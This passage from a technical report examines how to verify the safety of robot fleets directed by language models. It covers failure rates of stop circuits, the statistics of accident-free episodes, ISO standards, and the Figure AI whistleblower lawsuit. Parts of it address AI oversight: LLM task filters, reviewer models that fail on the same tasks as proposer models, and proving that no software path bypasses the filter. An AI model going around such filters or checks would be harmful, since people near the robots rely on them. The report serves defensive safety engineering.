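|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1 to 11 years |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 38 years |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 to 114 years |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |

Under the standard's usual method, the level depends on how serious the injury could be, how often people are exposed and whether they could avoid the danger. A light, slow arm in a busy office might cause only minor injuries and leave people time to step back, which gives level b. If a new policy drives a heavier arm faster, the injury could be serious and there may be no time to step back, which gives level e and lowers the highest permitted failure rate a hundredfold. A more capable robot can therefore make an unchanged stop circuit inadequate.

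Engineers reach the higher levels mainly through redundancy and self-testing. Suppose one stop channel fails dangerously once in 30 years on average, or 3.8 × 10⁻⁶ times per hour. With two independent channels and a daily test that finds any fault, both fail on the same day about 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ times per hour. But if 2% of failures disable both channels at once, perhaps through overheating or a bad batch of relays, those shared failures occur 7.6 × 10⁻⁸ times per hour, over 200 times as often. The same problem arises when two language-model calls screen a task using the same rules, and failure data is harder to get for them than for relays, whose manufacturers can usually supply it.

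Calculations like these depend on assumptions about the parts, so engineers also create faults deliberately. They cut a wire, jam a contact shut or freeze a torque sensor at its last reading, and check that the robot stops or does not start. If a later change could affect the function, they repeat the relevant part of the assessment.

A safety function can reach a high performance level even if its specification is poor. For example, a force-triggered pause can reach level e with a threshold high enough to break a finger. An emergency stop's rating covers everything from the button to the motors, but not the person who has to press the button. If a supervisor overlooks one danger in ten, upgrading the circuit from level d to level e will make no noticeable difference.

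The rating also doesn't suit a VLM that watches for people. If people approach the robot 20 times in an eight-hour day, a model with Gemini Robotics ER 2's score of 93% could miss a person about every six hours. Level d allows at most one dangerous failure per million hours, a rate more than 100,000 times lower. The comparison is crude, but refining it will not close a gap that large.

### A standard for robots with a known task

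ISO 10218, the industrial robot standard, has one part for robot manufacturers and one for installers. The 2011 edition generally required safety-related controls to reach performance level d and tolerate a single fault, unless a risk assessment justified something else. The 2025 revision instead sets requirements for individual safety functions. It also classifies robots by the harm they could do and adds cybersecurity requirements where an intrusion could affect safety.

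The revision refers to collaborative applications instead of collaborative robots, so the installer has to assess the whole application instead of the robot alone. This closes a loophole, because a buyer could previously assume that a "collaborative" arm was safe whatever it held.

Robots like those in AutoRT don't fit this scheme well. The LLM produced about 30 new instructions a day for seven months, and each instruction arguably created a new application.

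Software changes can be a reason to reassess a robot, just as fitting a new gripper is. Retraining a policy can change every movement the robot makes, and editing a line of the prompt can change what it attempts. If the team uses a language model over the internet, the supplier may update it without any action by the laboratory. Ahn and colleagues also expect the best results when the policy and the data collection "evolve in tandem." That would make retraining routine, and the robot would need a new assessment each time, even if the policy were retrained every night.

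A practical alternative to assessing each task is to assess an outer envelope. The team fixes the maximum speed, force, load and driving area in a component that the policy can't alter, and verifies that component under the worst commands any policy could send. Retraining within the envelope then requires no new physical tests, but changing the envelope, the gripper or the kind of building does. This works well for collisions, but it doesn't help with hazards like a toy left on a hot stove.

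Safety also has to be verified across whole tasks, because a robot can complete each step competently while an early misunderstanding sets up an accident several steps later. In *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, a survey of manipulation research up to April 2026, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) distinguish formal guarantees, statistical support and empirical heuristics. They warn against treating task success or general robustness as evidence of safety unless it can be linked to a reduced hazard.

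Some formal guarantees are possible even when a language model directs the robot. Ahn and colleagues built AutoRT's software as a "policy graph," in which each node does one job, such as driving, querying the LLM or picking something up. After every time step, the software checks a set of conditions to decide whether to pass control to another node, and only one of these conditions should be true at a time. Since the graph is ordinary code, engineers could list every route through it and prove that no task reaches the arm without passing the filter. This would rule out accidents in which the software skips the filter, but it wouldn't improve the filter's decisions.

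The filter itself has to be verified statistically. To be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of bad tasks, a team has to test it on about 300 of them without a single miss. Ahn and colleagues had 31 bad tasks in their ordinary rooms. The team would have to repeat the test after each change to the model or the prompt and regularly add new examples, because adjusting a prompt until it passes the same 300 tasks reveals little about how the filter will handle new ones.

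### How much do accident-free episodes prove?

Ahn and colleagues report no count of force-triggered pauses, emergency stops or injuries, so we can't point to a long record without injuries, which would be simpler evidence of safety. The 16 people they thank for help with data collection, evaluation and supervision presumably have some idea how often these events happened.

Suppose that all 77,000 episodes passed without an injury. If each episode carries the same independent risk p, the chance of a clean record over n episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper bound on p of about 3/n:

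3 / 77,000 ≈ 1 in 26,000

The record would therefore be compatible, at 95% confidence, with one injury in every 26,000 episodes, or about three in another project of the same size. Showing that the risk is below one in a million would take 3 million episodes without an injury, or about 23 years at AutoRT's pace. A single injury would raise that number to about 4.7 million episodes.

The figures are worse for the learned policy, the part of the system that is changing fastest. RT-2 ran only 936 episodes. Even if all of them had been harmless, the upper bound on the rate of harmful episodes would be about 1 in 312. The scripted policy's 73,293 episodes add little, because how a script picks up sponges is poor evidence of how a VLA will open a cupboard. Arguably, the count also has to restart from zero each time the policy is retrained.

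A fleet a hundred times larger could record 3 million episodes in under three months. But if the true risk of injury were 1 in 26,000 per episode, it would injure about 117 people. Counting injuries is therefore an unethical way to find out that a robot is dangerous, and it also takes a long time to show that a robot is safe.

Engineers can estimate the risk faster by measuring separately how often a hazard occurs and how often the guardrail fails. Suppose the logs show an unexpected contact with a person in one episode out of a hundred, and the team tests the force-triggered pause 3,000 times without a failure. The pause then fails in fewer than one contact in a thousand, so an unprotected contact happens in fewer than one episode in 100,000. A test rig that pushes on the arm once a minute could run the 3,000 tests in 50 hours. Establishing the same limit from episodes alone would take 300,000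 of them without an unprotected contact, about four times AutoRT's total.

This shortcut works only if the test contacts resemble real ones, including awkward contacts near the base of the arm. It also requires an accurate log of every contact and stop, so the counts missing from AutoRT would have practical use as well as improving transparency.

### The Figure AI lawsuit

A lawsuit against Figure AI, an American maker of humanoid robots, contains detailed but unproven allegations about a company without such a log. Robert Gruendel, the company's former head of product safety, filed the suit in federal court in the Northern District of California on 21 November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025).

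Gruendel claims that when he joined he found no formal safety procedures, incident reporting or risk assessment for the robots, according to Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots*. He says that a malfunctioning robot later punched a refrigerator's steel door, narrowly missing an employee and leaving a gash a quarter of an inch (6 mm) deep. According to Landymore's *Whistleblower Says He Was Fired for Warning Execs*, Gruendel set up an anonymous survey for staff to report injuries and near misses, and some employees took their concerns to him directly.

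The complaint alleges that in a July 2025 impact test, the company's Figure 02 robot moved at "super-human speed" and hit with a force "twenty times higher than the threshold of pain." Gruendel estimated that this was more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull. The press accounts give ratios instead of newtons, which makes the claim hard to check. The limits for collaborative robots use pressure to mark the onset of pain and force to mark the onset of injury, so a multiple of the pain threshold could refer to either pressure or force.

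In Gizmodo's account, Gruendel also alleges that Figure at first cooperated with his effort to add an emergency stop button to protect employees, then more or less dropped it. According to DDG's *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025), a law firm's summary, he had recommended keeping a certified emergency stop, and his last warnings were about the company ending its safety certification efforts. He also claims that the chief engineer had a safety feature removed because the engineer disliked how it looked.

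Figure dismissed Gruendel on 2 September 2025, citing a "change in direction," according to DDG's summary of the complaint. A company spokesperson told CNBC that Figure fired him for poor performance and that his allegations are "falsehoods" that the company will discredit in court. Coverage from the weeks after the filing reports no ruling on either account.

Even a verdict might not settle whether the robot was dangerous. One of the California laws Gruendel relies on protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation, so he could win without proving that his numbers for the robot's force are correct. Figure could win by showing it had other reasons to fire him.

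Figure AI's *F.02 Decommission* (2026) announced on 30 September 2026 that the company was retiring the F.02 robot because its successor's fleet was growing. The company chose to melt the robots down, and says it trained them in simulation to jump into a bucket of molten steel at a Finnish foundry its team had never visited. The jump is an unusual example of a policy acting in an unfamiliar place. The retirement also shows how quickly test results become outdated, since whatever Gruendel measured in 2025 applies to a machine the company no longer runs.

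Figure 02 had also spent 11 months at a BMW plant, where Figure says it helped produce more than 30,000 cars. This is evidence that the robot is useful, but Kim, Park and colleagues would be right not to count it as evidence of how hard the robot can hit someone.

### Robots that can fall over

The existing standards are a particularly poor fit for legged robots, which can fall when they lose power. ISO 25785-1, expected by mid-2028, will cover industrial mobile robots that have to balance actively. Several generations of robots could be released and replaced before then, and Figure is already preparing to launch its fourth.

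Developers have so far relied on their own solutions, such as Neura's controlled fold and Dexmate's wheeled base. Laboratories often suspend a humanoid from an overhead frame, which prevents falls but also keeps the robot from moving around a building. Others keep people out of the area where the robot could fall.

A wheeled robot that stays upright without power is usually the sensible choice for data collection. Legs are useful for stairs, but few of the tasks that AutoRT's LLM proposed needed legs. A team that wants data from a humanoid can barricade the room, with the barrier set back by at least the robot's height plus the distance it could travel while falling.

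### A verification list for a data-collection fleet

No published standard covers a fleet that generates its own tasks, so the following list combines established practice with inference. A team should finish the physical tests before the robots enter a shared building and repeat any items that a later change affects.

| What to verify | How | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Force-triggered pause | Measure contact force across the workspace at full speed, including near the base, and publish the threshold | DGUV's guidance on measuring contacts; publishing the threshold is inference |
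| Stop circuit | Set a required performance level, calculate the failure rate and inject faults | ISO 13849-1 |
| Supervisor's response | Stage harmless surprises without warning and time the whole stop, from event to standstill | Inference, extending Gill-Lakhowal's advice to time the withdrawal of authorisation |
| Speed, force and driving limits | Replace the policy with a program that sends the worst possible commands | Inference from the requirement by Kim, Chen and colleagues that every command pass through the safety layer |
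| Route from proposal to movement | Prove that no path through the software bypasses the task filter | Inference from the policy graph that Ahn and colleagues describe |
| Task filter | Show it at least 300 known bad tasks from the fleet's own rooms, with no misses | Inference; the number gives 95% confidence in a miss rate below 1% |
| Independence of the reviewing model | Count how often the proposer and the reviewer misjudge the same task | Inference; Kim, Chen and colleagues ask for such a measure |
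| Room clearing | Leave harmless dummy knives in the rooms and record how long staff take to find them | Inference |
| Incident log | Record every pause, stop, contact and near miss, along with hours run and the software version | Inference, prompted by the gap in AutoRT's published figures and the allegations against Figure |
| Reassessment after changes | List in advance which changes to the hardware, policy, model, prompt or building trigger which tests | ISO 10218:2025 for the application; Kim, Park and colleagues call for revalidation when the robot's body changes; the rest is inference |
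| Authority to stop the project | Name someone outside the project who can halt the fleet, and rehearse a halt | Inference; the University of Illinois already requires a committee's approval before experiments begin |
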